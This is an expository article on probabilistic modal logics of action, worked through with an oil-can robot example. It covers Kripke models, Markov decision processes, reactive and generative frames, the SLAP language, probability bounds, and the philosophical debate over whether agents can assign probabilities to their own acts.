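# Probabilistic modal logics of action: reasoning about an agent's chances of outcomes

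## Actions, possible outcomes and probabilities: the background

Probabilistic modal logics of action are formal languages for describing what an agent's actions are likely to bring about. A typical formula means "if the agent does a, the result is φ with probability at least q", where a names an action, φ describes a possible outcome, and q is a number between 0 and 1. Each language has an exact definition of when its formulas are true, so one can compute whether a formula holds in a given situation, or prove that it follows from other formulas. Logicians and computer scientists have used these languages to reason about programs that make random choices and about robots whose grippers sometimes fail to grasp an object.

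Probabilistic modal logics of action deal with how likely an agent is to get a result it wants if it takes a certain action. Answering this requires a list of the action's possible outcomes and a probability for each. Modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with necessity and possibility, could represent possible outcomes well before anyone added probabilities, so outcomes come first here.

### States, arrows, box and diamond

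A state is a complete description of how things stand, also called a possible world. It is complete relative to a chosen stock of propositions, basic statements that are each either true or false at a state. Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer (2013), in *On the Logical Specification of Probabilistic Transition Models*, imagine a robot that is short of oil and has an open can in front of it. They use three propositions: *full* (there is oil in the can), *holding* (the robot has the can in its gripper) and *drank* (the robot has drunk the oil). Three propositions allow eight combinations, and a simplified version of the story needs five of them:

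- the floor state, where *full* is true and the other two are false;
- the held state, where *full* and *holding* are true;
- the knocked-over state, where all three are false;
- the drank state, where *holding* and *drank* are true and the can is empty;
- the spilled state, where only *holding* is true.

Besides physical situations like these, states in the logic can be stages of a process or bare points in a graph, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* points out.

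A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, consists of a set of states, a relation for each action, and a valuation, which fixes the states at which each proposition is true. The relation for an action a is the set of pairs of states (s, t) such that doing a in s can lead to t. Each pair can be pictured as an arrow from s to t, labelled with the action's name. The simplified story has only five arrows. Three grab arrows leave the floor state. One goes to the held state, one goes to the knocked-over state, and one loops back to the floor state because the robot may miss. Two drink arrows leave the held state, one to the drank state and one to the spilled state.

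Two operators describe the possible outcomes of an action a. The box formula [a]φ is true at a state when φ is true at every state that an a-arrow reaches from there, which means that φ holds after every possible outcome of a. The diamond formula ⟨a⟩φ is true when φ is true at one or more of those states, which means that φ may result from a. Each operator can be defined from the other using negation. For example, ⟨a⟩φ = ¬[a]¬φ, because φ may result from a exactly when not every outcome makes φ false.

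We can evaluate the formula ⟨grab⟩⟨drink⟩*drank* at the floor state by working from the inside out. The proposition *drank* is true only at the drank state. So ⟨drink⟩*drank* is true only at the held state, the one state with a drink arrow to the drank state. The whole formula is then true wherever a grab arrow leads to the held state. The floor state has such an arrow, so the formula is true there, which means the robot may grab the can and then may drink. The corresponding guarantee fails at the first step, because two of the three grab arrows from the floor state end where the robot holds nothing, making [grab]*holding* false there.

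When an action is impossible at a state, every box formula for that action is true there. No drink arrow leaves the floor state, so [drink]*drank* and [drink]¬*drank* are both true there because neither has a counterexample. The formula ⟨drink⟩⊤, where ⊤ is a formula that is true everywhere, means that the robot can drink. It is false at the floor state and true at the held state.

Giving each action its own box operator comes from the study of computer programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*, Vaughan Pratt introduced dynamic logic in 1976, and Fischer and Ladner defined its propositional form in 1979. Its actions are programs. The formula A → [α]B means that if A is true beforehand, every run of α that terminates successfully ends with B true, which is the right property to prove for a program that must never give a wrong answer.

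### What the arrows leave out

Two oil-can robots can differ greatly in their chances of success and still satisfy the same formulas. Suppose one has a new gripper and gets hold of the can 99 times in 100, while the other has a worn gripper and succeeds once in 100. For both, a grab can end in any of the same three ways, so ⟨grab⟩*holding* is true and [grab]*holding* is false. Every other formula of the language also has the same truth value for both robots, because the definitions of box and diamond refer only to arrows and propositions, which are the same for both.

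This is a serious loss for an agent that has to choose, because the box rules out an action that works 99 times in 100, while the diamond allows one that works only once in 100. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe the same gap in AI planning. The classical aim was a plan guaranteed to reach its goal, and the newer aim was a plan with high expected utility, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One standard they mention for judging a robot is whether it reaches the goal with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding disaster, and boxes and diamonds can express neither condition.

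### Adding the numbers

A probability distribution over a finite set of states gives each state a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability that φ holds is the sum of the numbers at the states where φ is true. To put probabilities into a Kripke model, one replaces the set of states that an action can reach with a distribution over states, one for each state and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* illustrates this with a machine that has two buttons. In one of its states, pressing button a leaves the machine in that state with probability 1/2, while pressing button b does so with probability 1/4. Either button may leave the machine as it is, but the probabilities distinguish the two. Below, P(a, φ) is the probability that doing a in the current state leads to a state where φ holds.

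With finitely many states, the old arrows can be recovered by drawing one wherever the probability is above zero. Then ⟨a⟩φ is true exactly when P(a, φ) is greater than 0. In larger models, "possible" and "has non-zero probability" are no longer equivalent. Haddawy (1996), in *A logic of time, chance, and action for representing plans*, gives the example of picking a real number at random between 0 and 1. Each number has probability zero, yet one of them is picked. A logic meant for such cases needs a separate operator for possibility.

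A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that chooses actions under this kind of uncertainty. According to lecture slides from the University of Basel, researchers have studied such models since the 1950s. The agent is in some state and picks one of the actions applicable there, and the state and action together determine a distribution over the next state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Its attempt to move to the next room might work 90% of the time and otherwise leave it where it was. An MDP usually also has rewards, numbers that measure how good a state or an action is for the agent. The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the next state. Boutilier and colleagues stress that this is a property of the model, not of the system being modelled.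 If a robot's grip weakened with every failed attempt, the three propositions above would no longer be enough, but a model whose states included the number of failures could satisfy the assumption again, though it would have more states.

### The oil-can robot

With numbers on its arrows, the oil-can story becomes a small MDP without rewards. It will serve as the example from here on.

| State before | Action | Outcome | Probability | State after |
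|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: can full, on the floor | grab | held | 0.7 | Held: can full, in the gripper |
| Floor: can full, on the floor | grab | missed | 0.2 | Floor: unchanged |
| Floor: can full, on the floor | grab | knocked over | 0.1 | Knocked over: can empty, not in the gripper |
| Held: can full, in the gripper | drink | drank | 0.85 | Drank: can empty, oil in the robot |
| Held: can full, in the gripper | drink | spilled | 0.15 | Spilled: can empty, oil wasted |

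An action is executable in a state if it has a probability distribution over next states from that state. Grab is executable only in the floor state, and drink only in the held state. Neither is executable once the can is empty, so a robot that has not drunk by then will never drink.

The figures 0.7, 0.85 and 0.15 come from Rens and colleagues. Their axioms give a 0.3 chance that the robot is not holding the full can after a grab, but they don't specify what happened to the oil. Here we assume that this 0.3 consists of a 0.2 chance of a harmless miss and a 0.1 chance of a spill. We separate the two failures because they leave the robot in very different positions, and after a miss it can try again.

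We find single-step probabilities by adding the probabilities of the outcomes in which the formula is true. From the floor state, P(grab, *holding*) is 0.7. P(grab, *full*) is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, because the can is still full after either a success or a miss. P(grab, ¬*drank*) is 1, because no outcome of a grab puts oil in the robot.

Rewards would be easy to add. *A Logic for Specifying Agent Actions and Observations with Probability* (Rens, Lakemeyer and Meyer, 2012) uses an earlier version of this example, in which the robot receives five units of reward for grabbing a full can and ten for drinking from it.

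### Attempts, histories and chance

The word "grab" in the table is slightly misleading, since a robot that knocks the can over has not, in ordinary English, grabbed it. Here "grab" means trying to grab, and the probabilities cover both success and failure. Haddawy's logic separates trying from succeeding by defining an action as an attempt together with the event that counts as its successful occurrence, such as turning the key and the car's starting. In his example, the weather is frosty with probability 0.7. Turning the key always starts the car in milder weather but works only 57% of the time in frost, so a driver who tries it succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.57, or about 0.7. Separating the two parts also allows the logic to represent effects of the attempt alone. For example, someone who tries to lift a very heavy object may strain his back without lifting it.

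The basic elements of Haddawy's models are whole world-histories, or complete courses of events, rather than the momentary states in the table. Histories that agree up to a time t branch apart afterwards, so each moment has one past and many possible futures. A sentence is inevitable at t if it is true in every history that shares the actual past up to t. Its chance at t is the probability, at that time, of the histories in which it is true. The chance of anything already past, such as yesterday's train having left on time, is therefore 0 or 1, even if people don't know which.

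Because the operators carry times, the language can express statements that the plain box and diamond cannot. Haddawy's earlier paper *Time, Chance, and Action* has formulas for "I won the lottery even though it was unlikely" and "there is a 50% chance that at noon the train crash will be inevitable". It also derives the rule that the chance of an event now equals the average of its possible later chances, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone picks at random between a fair coin and one that lands heads 70% of the time, then flips the chosen coin. The chance of heads will be either 0.5 or 0.7 after the choice, so before the choice it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6.

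The 1996 logic also allows quantification over objects, times and probability values, which makes it so expressive that no system of axioms and rules can prove every sentence that is valid in it. This did not much trouble Haddawy, who wanted a precise language for stating a planning program's assumptions and proving the program correct. He did not expect anyone to plan by running a theorem prover on the logic, which he thought would be too slow anyway. Others have wanted machines to reason in the logic itself, and they find its incompleteness harder to accept.

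### Two lines of work

The first line of work concerned programs and processes. Reif (1980), in *Logics for probabilistic programming*, extended Pratt's dynamic logic to programs with random branching. It introduced a formula for "with measure at least σ, p holds after executing program a", an early form of the probability bound that later logics attach to single actions. Dexter Kozen published a mathematical semantics for probabilistic programs in 1981. Feldman and Harel (1984), in *A probabilistic dynamic logic*, extended that semantics and gave axioms that, together with the truths of a suitable theory of analysis, prove every valid formula. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*, with a full version in 1991, turned to processes. They counted two states as behaving alike when each action has the same probability of leading from either state into any given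 class of equivalent states.

The second line of work began in AI, with planning and robots. It includes Haddawy's 1996 logic and *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999; preliminary version 1995), which adds unreliable actions and degrees of belief to the situation calculus, an established first-order language for describing change. Between 2012 and 2015, Rens and his colleagues chose a smaller, modal language, largely because they wanted questions in it to be decidable, meaning that a procedure that always finishes can answer them. *SLAP* (Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer, 2014) gives such a procedure for a logic of probabilistic actions. *A Modal Logic for the Decision-Theoretic Projection Problem* (Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer, 2015) gives one for questions about what an agent should believe, and how much utility it can expect,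 after a series of actions and observations. Work on the subject continues with *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026), which studies a language that can compare how likely an agent takes the same event to be after two different actions.

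## Frames whose labelled transitions carry probabilities

A probabilistic labelled frame consists of a set of states, a set of action labels, and a number T(s, a, t) from 0 to 1 for every state s, action a and state t. T(s, a, t) is the probability that doing a in s leads to t. For each s and a, the sum of T(s, a, t) over all states t must be 1 or 0. If the sum is 1, a is executable in s, and the numbers form a probability distribution over next states. If the sum is 0, a cannot happen in s. The value of P(a, φ) at s is the sum of T(s, a, t) over the states t where φ is true.

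The oil-can robot's frame has five states and two action labels, so it needs 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 numbers. Only the five probabilities in the robot's table, such as T(floor, grab, held) = 0.7, are above zero. The numbers sum to 1 for grab in the floor state and for drink in the held state, and to 0 for each of the other eight pairs of state and action.

Since ⊤ is true everywhere, P(a, ⊤) is 1 where a is executable and 0 where it isn't. Rens and colleagues use this to state executability inside their language. The definition lets the modeller decide which actions are executable in which states. Their robot can grab the can whenever its gripper is free, even if the can is empty, and an empty can is easier to grab (0.9 against 0.7). It can also lift an empty can to its mouth. The five-state version rules out both actions when the can is empty.

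Rens and colleagues also identify each state with an assignment of truth values, so a frame with three propositions has at most eight states. In such a frame, a robot's state can't depend on whether its gripper is worn or new unless a proposition describes the gripper's condition. Under the general definition, two states can agree on every proposition and still differ in the probabilities of an action's outcomes.

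### Totals other than 0 and 1

If someone forgot the line for a harmless miss, the probabilities for grab in the floor state would add up to 0.8, with P(grab, *holding*) = 0.7 and P(grab, ¬*holding*) = 0.1. The chance of failure would no longer be 1 minus the chance of success, so any inference that relied on that rule would be wrong.

Renaming actions can raise the total probability of a state's transitions with the same label above 1. Van Glabbeek, Smolka and colleagues (1990), in *Reactive, Generative, and Stratified Models of Probabilistic Processes*, give the example of a process in which action a leads to X with probability 1 and action b leads to Y with probability 1. Renaming b to a produces two a-transitions of probability 1 each, for a total of 2. The same would happen if a modeller of a two-armed robot merged "grab with the left arm" and "grab with the right arm" into "grab". Dividing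 by 2 would bring the total back to 1, but would add the assumption that the arms are equally likely to act. Van Glabbeek and colleagues also point out that, with such rescaling, swapping one part of a system for an equivalent part could change how the whole behaves.

Some frames allow totals below 1. Blute, Desharnais and colleagues (1997), in *Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, do so because the mathematics still works and is often tidier. For processes that choose their own actions, van Glabbeek and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of deadlock, where the process does nothing more. Where someone else chooses the action, the natural interpretation is the chance that the attempt gets no response. If the gripper's motor failed to start one time in ten, the total for grab would be 0.9. The 0.2 chance of a miss is different, because a miss is an ordinary outcome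 with a next state.

Giving every impossible action a loop back to the same state hides the difference between an action that changes nothing and one that cannot happen. With a grab loop at the drank state, for example, P(grab, *drank*) would be 1 there, although the robot cannot grab at all. According to Blute and colleagues, the traditional literature on Markov processes often adds such loops to states with no way out, and this does no harm if the only question is which states the system eventually reaches.

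### When the states form a continuum

If the robot's state included the exact weight of the oil, a spill might leave any amount in the can, and each exact amount would typically have probability zero. Every T(s, drink, t) would then be 0 even though drinking was possible. Blute and colleagues therefore define the probability of moving from a state into a set of states. Their labelled Markov process has a set of states, a family of measurable sets of states, and, for each action, a function k(s, E) that gives the probability that the action leads from s into the measurable set E. For a fixed s, k(s, E) must be a probability measure in E if the action can happen in s, and zero for every E if it cannot.

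The sets must be measurable because a continuum has subsets to which ordinary measures, such as length, cannot consistently give any value. k must also vary with s in such a way that, for every measurable E and every number q, the states from which the action leads into E with probability at least q form a measurable set. Without this condition, some formulas would have no definite truth value. For example, a formula may concern the probability that a push moves the can to a place where a grab would succeed with probability at least 0.7. That probability is defined only if the states in which the grab would be this likely to succeed form a measurable set.

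Dividing a continuum into a few regions doesn't always work. In an example from Blute and colleagues, the state is the gas pressure in a tank, and the actions are measuring the pressure, injecting gas and pumping gas out. Injection is impossible above one threshold and pumping is impossible below another, so the thresholds divide the pressures into three regions. These regions can't in general serve as the states of a model, because the chance of crossing a threshold depends on the exact pressure, and so there is no single probability of going from "middle" to "high". Panangaden (2008), in *Labelled Markov Processes*, makes the same point about a craft steering between two boundaries, and adds that a modeller who discretises at the start can't refine the model later.

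### Reactive and generative frames

In all the frames so far, something outside the frame chooses the action. Computer scientists call such frames reactive, and van Glabbeek and colleagues explain them using Robin Milner's picture of a process as a box with buttons. An observer presses a button, and unless it is locked, it goes down and the box moves to a new state according to the probability distribution for that button. The frame doesn't specify how likely the observer is to press it. The oil-can frame is reactive because it describes the results of a grab but not whether the robot will grab.

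A reactive frame has what a planner needs to compare actions. It cannot say how likely the robot is to be holding the can one step from now, if the robot might do something other than grab. A generative frame can. In each state it has one distribution over pairs of an action and a next state, so the action is random too. Suppose the robot could also wait, which changes nothing, and that in the floor state it grabs with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. The pairs then have these probabilities:

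| Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| grab | held | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| grab | floor | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| grab | knocked over | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| wait | floor | 0.4 |

The robot will be holding the can after one step with probability 0.42. Dividing the three grab entries by 0.6, the probability of grabbing, gives back 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Any other non-zero probability of grabbing would give the same three numbers, so the reactive frame contains strictly less information.

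Generative frames can give unintended probabilities when an action becomes unavailable. Van Glabbeek and colleagues describe an operating system that should give one third of its processor time to a memory-cleaning program and split the rest equally between two users. A generative frame assigns each of these three actions probability 1/3. If one user loses access, rescaling gives the cleaning program and the remaining user 1/2 each, although the cleaning program should still get 1/3. Their stratified model avoids this by nesting the choices. The system first chooses between cleaning (1/3) and the users (2/3), and then between the two users. When one user drops out, the other gets the full 2/3.

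### Several distributions for one action

Neither kind of frame suits a case where the outcome depends on something whose probability nobody knows. Suppose the floor under the can may be dry or greasy. On a dry floor a grab has the usual probabilities, but on a greasy floor it succeeds with probability 0.4. The frames in Hennessy's *Exploring probabilistic bisimulations, part I* (2012) can represent this. They are a slight variation on the probabilistic automata of Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch. Each transition is a triple of a state, an action and a probability distribution over next states, and a state may have several transitions with the same action. If no state has more than one transition per action, the frame is a reactive frame in different notation.

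With two distributions for grab in the floor state, P(grab, *holding*) can be either 0.7 or 0.4. It can also take values in between if a scheduler, the device that resolves such open choices, may choose at random. A scheduler that used each distribution half the time would give 0.55. Hennessy notes that the more mainstream definition of equivalence between states allows for random choice. Under that definition, adding the half-and-half mixture as a third grab transition would make no difference, because a scheduler could already produce it.

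These frames are less suitable if the unknown condition stays the same from one attempt to the next. After a miss the robot is back in the floor state, and a scheduler may use the dry-floor distribution for one attempt and the greasy-floor distribution for the next. To keep the floor the same throughout, the modeller has to split the floor state into a dry state and a greasy state. This replaces the open choice about the action with uncertainty about the starting state.

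### Probabilities at states instead of on arrows

*Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2025) uses frames with a plain relation for each action, as in a Kripke model, and a separate probability measure at each state, so the transitions themselves carry no probabilities. In its example, a robot fetching an item from a warehouse brings the right one with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. Flipping the switch is an ordinary transition from the dark starting state to the lit one. It raises the probability of the right item because the two states have different measures. A plain relation can also represent the uncertainty of someone who cannot see whether the light is on. It connects the two starting states without giving either a probability, which is appropriate if the person has no idea how likely each one is. The paper pairs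 these frames with a many-valued language, in which a formula's truth value can be a probability.

This design cannot directly represent a state where two actions give an outcome different probabilities. In the floor state, *holding* has probability 0.7 after a grab and 0 after a wait, and a single measure cannot give both. One solution is to add an intermediate state, "grab under way", which has a plain arrow leading to it and a measure with the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The warehouse example avoids the problem because each of its starting states already represents a robot about to do one particular job.

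Fagin and Halpern had earlier used more general frames, which Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár describe for comparison. In these frames, every agent has its own probability space at every state, and the family of events that have a probability may change from state to state. The measurability condition for labelled Markov processes requires a common family of events, so it can't be applied here. Fagin and Halpern therefore use the inner measure of an event such as "the probability of E is at least r", which is roughly the largest probability of any measurable set inside it. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár avoid the issue by giving probabilities only to Boolean combinations of basic propositions.

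### Noise as nature's choice

Another design comes from work on the situation calculus, a language that Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque extended to unreliable actions. This design treats a noisy action as a random choice by nature among deterministic ones. Grab becomes three actions with fixed results: a clean catch, a miss and a knock. When the robot decides to grab, one of these occurs, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. In general, T(s, a, t) is the total probability of the deterministic variants of a that lead from s to t.

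Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2012), in *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories*, do much the same with chance variables. When their robot tries to go to location a, the variable that determines whether it arrives takes the value "ok" with probability 0.95 and "fail" with probability 0.05. The advantage is that rules for deterministic actions still apply. If the robot is carrying an object, an ordinary rule moves the object with it, so the object's final location doesn't need a separate probability.

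Their language also lets a modeller leave some outcomes without probabilities. After a failed move, the robot may be lost or at any location other than its target, and none of these outcomes has a probability. If two objects lie in the same place, the robot's pickup action may get either one, again without probabilities. Eiter and Lukasiewicz quote Halpern and Tuttle, who thought it "inappropriate, both philosophically and pragmatically" to put probabilities on a choice that is inherently nondeterministic. One limitation is that the distribution of a chance variable can depend on the action but not on the state. A grab that works with probability 0.7 on a full can and 0.9 on an empty one therefore needs two chance variables and rules for when each one matters.

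Splitting noise into deterministic actions can also require facts that a reactive frame doesn't contain. Suppose the robot could scoop up the can instead, with success probability 0.6. The reactive frame gives the success probabilities for grabbing (0.7) and scooping (0.6), but not the probability that *both* would have worked, which could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. A chance variable that governs both actions must specify that probability.

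Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, discusses a similar contrast in decision theory. Leonard Savage represented an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, with one probability distribution over the states. Peter Fishburn gave each act its own distribution over consequences, as a reactive frame does. One can turn Fishburn's models into Savage's by letting a "state of the world" specify what every available act would lead to. Such a state is a long list of claims about what would happen if the agent performed each act. Spohn found this unnatural and preferred Fishburn's models.

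### May an agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

Spohn also preferred them because they contain no probabilities for acts. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does contain such probabilities, because it uses one distribution for acts, states and consequences together, much as a generative frame has one for actions and outcomes. Spohn's claim is about the agent making the decision, who in his view should have no probability for the act, and an observer can still judge how likely the robot is to grab.

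Spohn gives two arguments against assigning probabilities to one's own acts. The first is that such a probability plays no part in the choice. The agent considers how good the outcomes of each act would be and picks the best act, however probable it was. The second concerns betting, which many philosophers use to measure degrees of belief. Someone who thinks an event has probability 2/3 should think it fair to pay 2 for a bet that returns 3, or 4 for one that returns 6. Bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), illustrates the argument with an agent who prefers act B to act A but would switch for a gain of more than 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and returns 15 is worth taking, because the agent can then do A and gain 5. A bet that costs 4 and returns 6 has the same odds but gains only 2, so the agent turns it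 down. The agent's decision depends on the gain, not the odds, so there seems to be no betting rate that could count as the probability of A.

If Spohn is right, the agent must also do without probabilities for events that depend on its choice. The agent can grab or wait, and *holding* has probability 0.7 given a grab and 0 given a wait. An agent that gave *holding* an overall probability of 0.42 would be committed to a probability of 0.42/0.7 = 0.6 that it will grab.

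In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Isaac Levi argues for the same conclusion from the purpose of rational choice. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers a bet that pays S if the agent does a. The agent now has four options, since either act can be combined with taking or refusing the bet. At any price up to S, doing a and taking the bet is at least as good as every other option. The fair price is therefore S and the betting rate is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent must be certain of doing a. But Levi also holds that an act is not available to someone who is certain not to do it, so b was not an option. By the same reasoning, no inferior act is available, and there is nothing for a theory of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by not assigning probabilities to the acts.

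Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's betting argument relies on the kind of prediction it is meant to rule out, since taking a bet on A makes sense only if the agent is confident of then doing A. He objects to Levi that an agent willing to do two things together need not be willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if the swerve might not happen. Likewise, an agent that might not do A has reason to refuse an expensive bet on it. Rabinowicz concedes that the offer of a bet can change how likely the agent is to act, so a betting rate cannot measure the probability the act had before the offer. He takes this to show that degrees of belief can differ from betting rates, not that the agent has no degree of belief.

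He also thinks these probabilities can be useful. An agent may reasonably spend less time considering an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose. In other cases, the agent's own leaning is evidence about the world. In the story "Death in Damascus", a man wants to avoid Death, who has probably predicted which city he will be in. The more he leans towards one city, the more likely Death is to be waiting there, and the better the other city looks. His shifting deliberation is hard to describe without probabilities for what he will do.

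Levi answers that the driver's doubt is irrelevant to his argument, because the agent chooses the act and the bet together, and an option in his sense is something the agent is sure to carry out once it is chosen. This is a fair defence, but Levi also makes clear that his conclusion depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. He accepts that an agent could coherently have probabilities for its own acts, and says only that they would be useless in deliberation. This claim is weaker than saying that deliberation and prediction are incompatible, and Rabinowicz's examples directly challenge it.

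In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects many of the main arguments against probabilities for one's own acts and suggests several theoretical roles for such probabilities. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that predicting and deciding are distinct. In its example, scientists can control what a volunteer does through a chip in her brain. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she predicts that she will go. Her prediction rests on evidence, whereas a decision to go would rest on her reasons for going. One could accept this distinction and still think that an agent can predict and decide at the same time.

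Reactive frames don't require us to settle whether agents can assign probabilities to their own acts. They only give probabilities for outcomes given an act, which Spohn, Levi and Rabinowicz all accept. A generative frame also gives probabilities for the acts themselves. This is more controversial as a description of the agent's own view, but only for the choice it is making now. Levi allows an agent to predict its later choices as it would predict anyone else's, so a robot deciding whether to grab could still estimate how likely it is to drink afterwards.

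## Saying how likely one action is to succeed

The bounded action modality turns the number P(a, φ) into a formula that is either true or false. For an action a, a formula φ and a rational number q from 0 to 1, the formula ⟨a⟩≥q φ is true at a state exactly when P(a, φ) is at least q there. Evaluating it means adding up the probabilities of the outcomes where φ is true and comparing the total with q.

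In the oil-can robot's floor state, three formulas work out as follows:

- ⟨grab⟩≥0.7 *holding* is true. P(grab, *holding*) is exactly 0.7.
- ⟨grab⟩≥0.95 *full* is false. P(grab, *full*) is only 0.9.
- ⟨drink⟩≥0.5 *drank* is false. Drink is not executable here, so there is nothing to add up and the total is 0. In the held state the total is 0.85 and the same formula is true.

The modality comes from Larsen and Skou's work on probabilistic processes. *Expressiveness of probabilistic modal logics*, by Clerc, Fijalkow and colleagues, introduces it as "at least p" but formally defines it as "strictly greater than p". Under the strict definition, the first formula above would be false.

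When an action's total probability is always 0 or 1, the choice between "at least" and "greater than" hardly matters, because we can use negation to express one in terms of the other. For q above 0, P(a, φ) is at least q exactly when a is executable and P(a, ¬φ) is not greater than 1 − q. This translation fails for totals between 0 and 1, which Clerc and colleagues also allow. For the gripper whose motor fails to start one time in ten, P(grab, *holding*) is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and P(grab, ¬*holding*) is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The translation fails at q = 0.7, because 0.27 is not greater than 0.3 but 0.63 is less than 0.7.

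When the states form a continuum, *Expressiveness of Probabilistic Modal Logics, Revisited*, by Fijalkow, Klin and Panangaden, counts the formula as true if φ holds throughout some measurable set of states that the action reaches with probability above the threshold.

### Exact values: the language of SLAP

Rens and colleagues built SLAP, the Specification Logic of Actions with Probability, around exact values instead of bounds. Their formula [α]q φ is true at a state when P(α, φ) equals q. The grammar has three layers, in which "::=" means "can have the form" and a vertical bar separates the alternatives:

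- φ ::= p | ⊤ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ
- Φ ::= φ | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | [α]q φ
- Ψ ::= □Φ | Inv(α, φ, {p1, …, pm})

The first layer contains propositional formulas, built from basic propositions p. The second adds probabilities of single actions. In the third, □Φ means that Φ is true in every possible world, and Inv is shorthand for the propositions that an action leaves unchanged, which is useful in writing specifications.

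The lowercase φ after [α]q must come from the first layer, so these operators can't be nested. For example, □[grab]0.7 *holding* is a formula of SLAP, but [grab]0.7 [drink]0.85 *drank* is not. Rens and colleagues needed the language only to specify transitions, and single steps are enough for that. Larsen and Skou's modality can be nested, and nested bounds are one way to reason about plans.

An example from Rens and colleagues concerns a robot that faces an empty can and is not holding it. They ask whether a grab would get hold of the can with probability 0.9 and miss it with probability 0.1, leaving it empty either way:

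(¬*full* ∧ ¬*holding*) → ([grab]0.9 (¬*full* ∧ *holding*) ∧ [grab]0.1 (¬*full* ∧ ¬*holding*))

This follows from their axioms, but it is false at the knocked-over state in our five-state frame, where the robot cannot grab and both probabilities are 0.

Lower bounds can express exact probabilities. For q above 0, [a]q φ is equivalent to ⟨a⟩≥q φ ∧ ⟨a⟩≥1−q ¬φ. The probabilities of φ and ¬φ cannot add up to more than 1, so neither can exceed its bound.

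Exact values cannot express bounds in a single formula. Suppose a SLAP formula were true exactly when a grab gets hold of the can with probability at least 0.7. Take two robots whose grabs either succeed or harmlessly miss, one with a success probability just above 0.7 and the other just below. Because the formula contains only finitely many numbers, we can choose these probabilities so that neither they nor the matching failure probabilities appear in it. Every part of the form [grab]q φ then has the same truth value for both robots, so the whole formula cannot be true for one and false for the other. This is a practical weakness, because trials with a gripper can give good evidence that the probability is at least 0.7, but hardly ever that it is exactly 0.7.

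A more general operator can express both exact probabilities and lower bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ognjanović and Rašković's formula QF φ, which means that the probability of φ belongs to the set F. The probability is exactly q if F contains only q, and at least q if F contains every number from q to 1.

### What follows from a bound

A lower bound implies any smaller one, so ⟨a⟩≥0.7 φ implies ⟨a⟩≥0.6 φ. This isn't true of exact values, since [grab]0.7 *holding* rules out [grab]0.6 *holding*. Lower bounds also carry over to weaker outcomes. If ψ is true in every state where φ is true, then ⟨a⟩≥q φ implies ⟨a⟩≥q ψ, because the sum for ψ includes every term in the sum for φ.

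Combining two outcomes usually lowers the bound. Suppose a clumsier robot's grab knocks the can over with probability 0.1 and strains the gripper with probability 0.1, but never does both. The can stays full with probability 0.9 and the gripper stays sound with probability 0.9, but both happen with probability only 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the two accidents always happened together, the answer would be 0.9. The general law is that ⟨a⟩≥q φ and ⟨a⟩≥r ψ together imply ⟨a⟩≥q+r−1 (φ ∧ ψ), provided that q + r is at least 1. The proof uses the identity

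P(a, φ) + P(a, ψ) = P(a, φ ∧ ψ) + P(a, φ ∨ ψ).

The left side is at least q + r and the last term is at most 1, so P(a, φ ∧ ψ) is at least q + r − 1.

The loss grows with the number of requirements. If ten requirements each hold after an action with probability 0.99, the law guarantees only that all ten hold together with probability at least 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Patrick Suppes's more general result that, in any valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the premises are false.

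Because of this failure, such bounds cannot be box operators. If φ and ψ are each true at every state the arrows reach, then so is φ ∧ ψ, so a box satisfies the conjunction law however one draws the arrows. Logicians call a modal operator normal if it satisfies this law and a few others that hold for every box. No threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives a normal operator.

Such a bound doesn't behave like a diamond either. If φ ∨ ψ may result from an action, then φ may result or ψ may result, but φ ∨ ψ can have probability at least 0.9 when neither φ nor ψ does. For example, after a grab from the floor, *full* has probability 0.9, but full and held has probability 0.7, and full but not held has probability 0.2.

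The conjunction law still fails when "probably" replaces the numerical threshold. Herzig studied belief and action together with an operator meaning that a proposition is more probable than its negation, and this operator is non-normal for the same reason. If an action has three equally likely outcomes, the first probably won't happen (probability 2/3), and the same is true of the second, but the probability that neither happens is only 1/3.

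### When the action cannot happen

In ordinary probability theory, the probability of ¬φ is 1 minus the probability of φ. For actions, this holds only where the action is executable. Every possible next state satisfies either φ or ¬φ, so in general

P(a, φ) + P(a, ¬φ) = P(a, ⊤),

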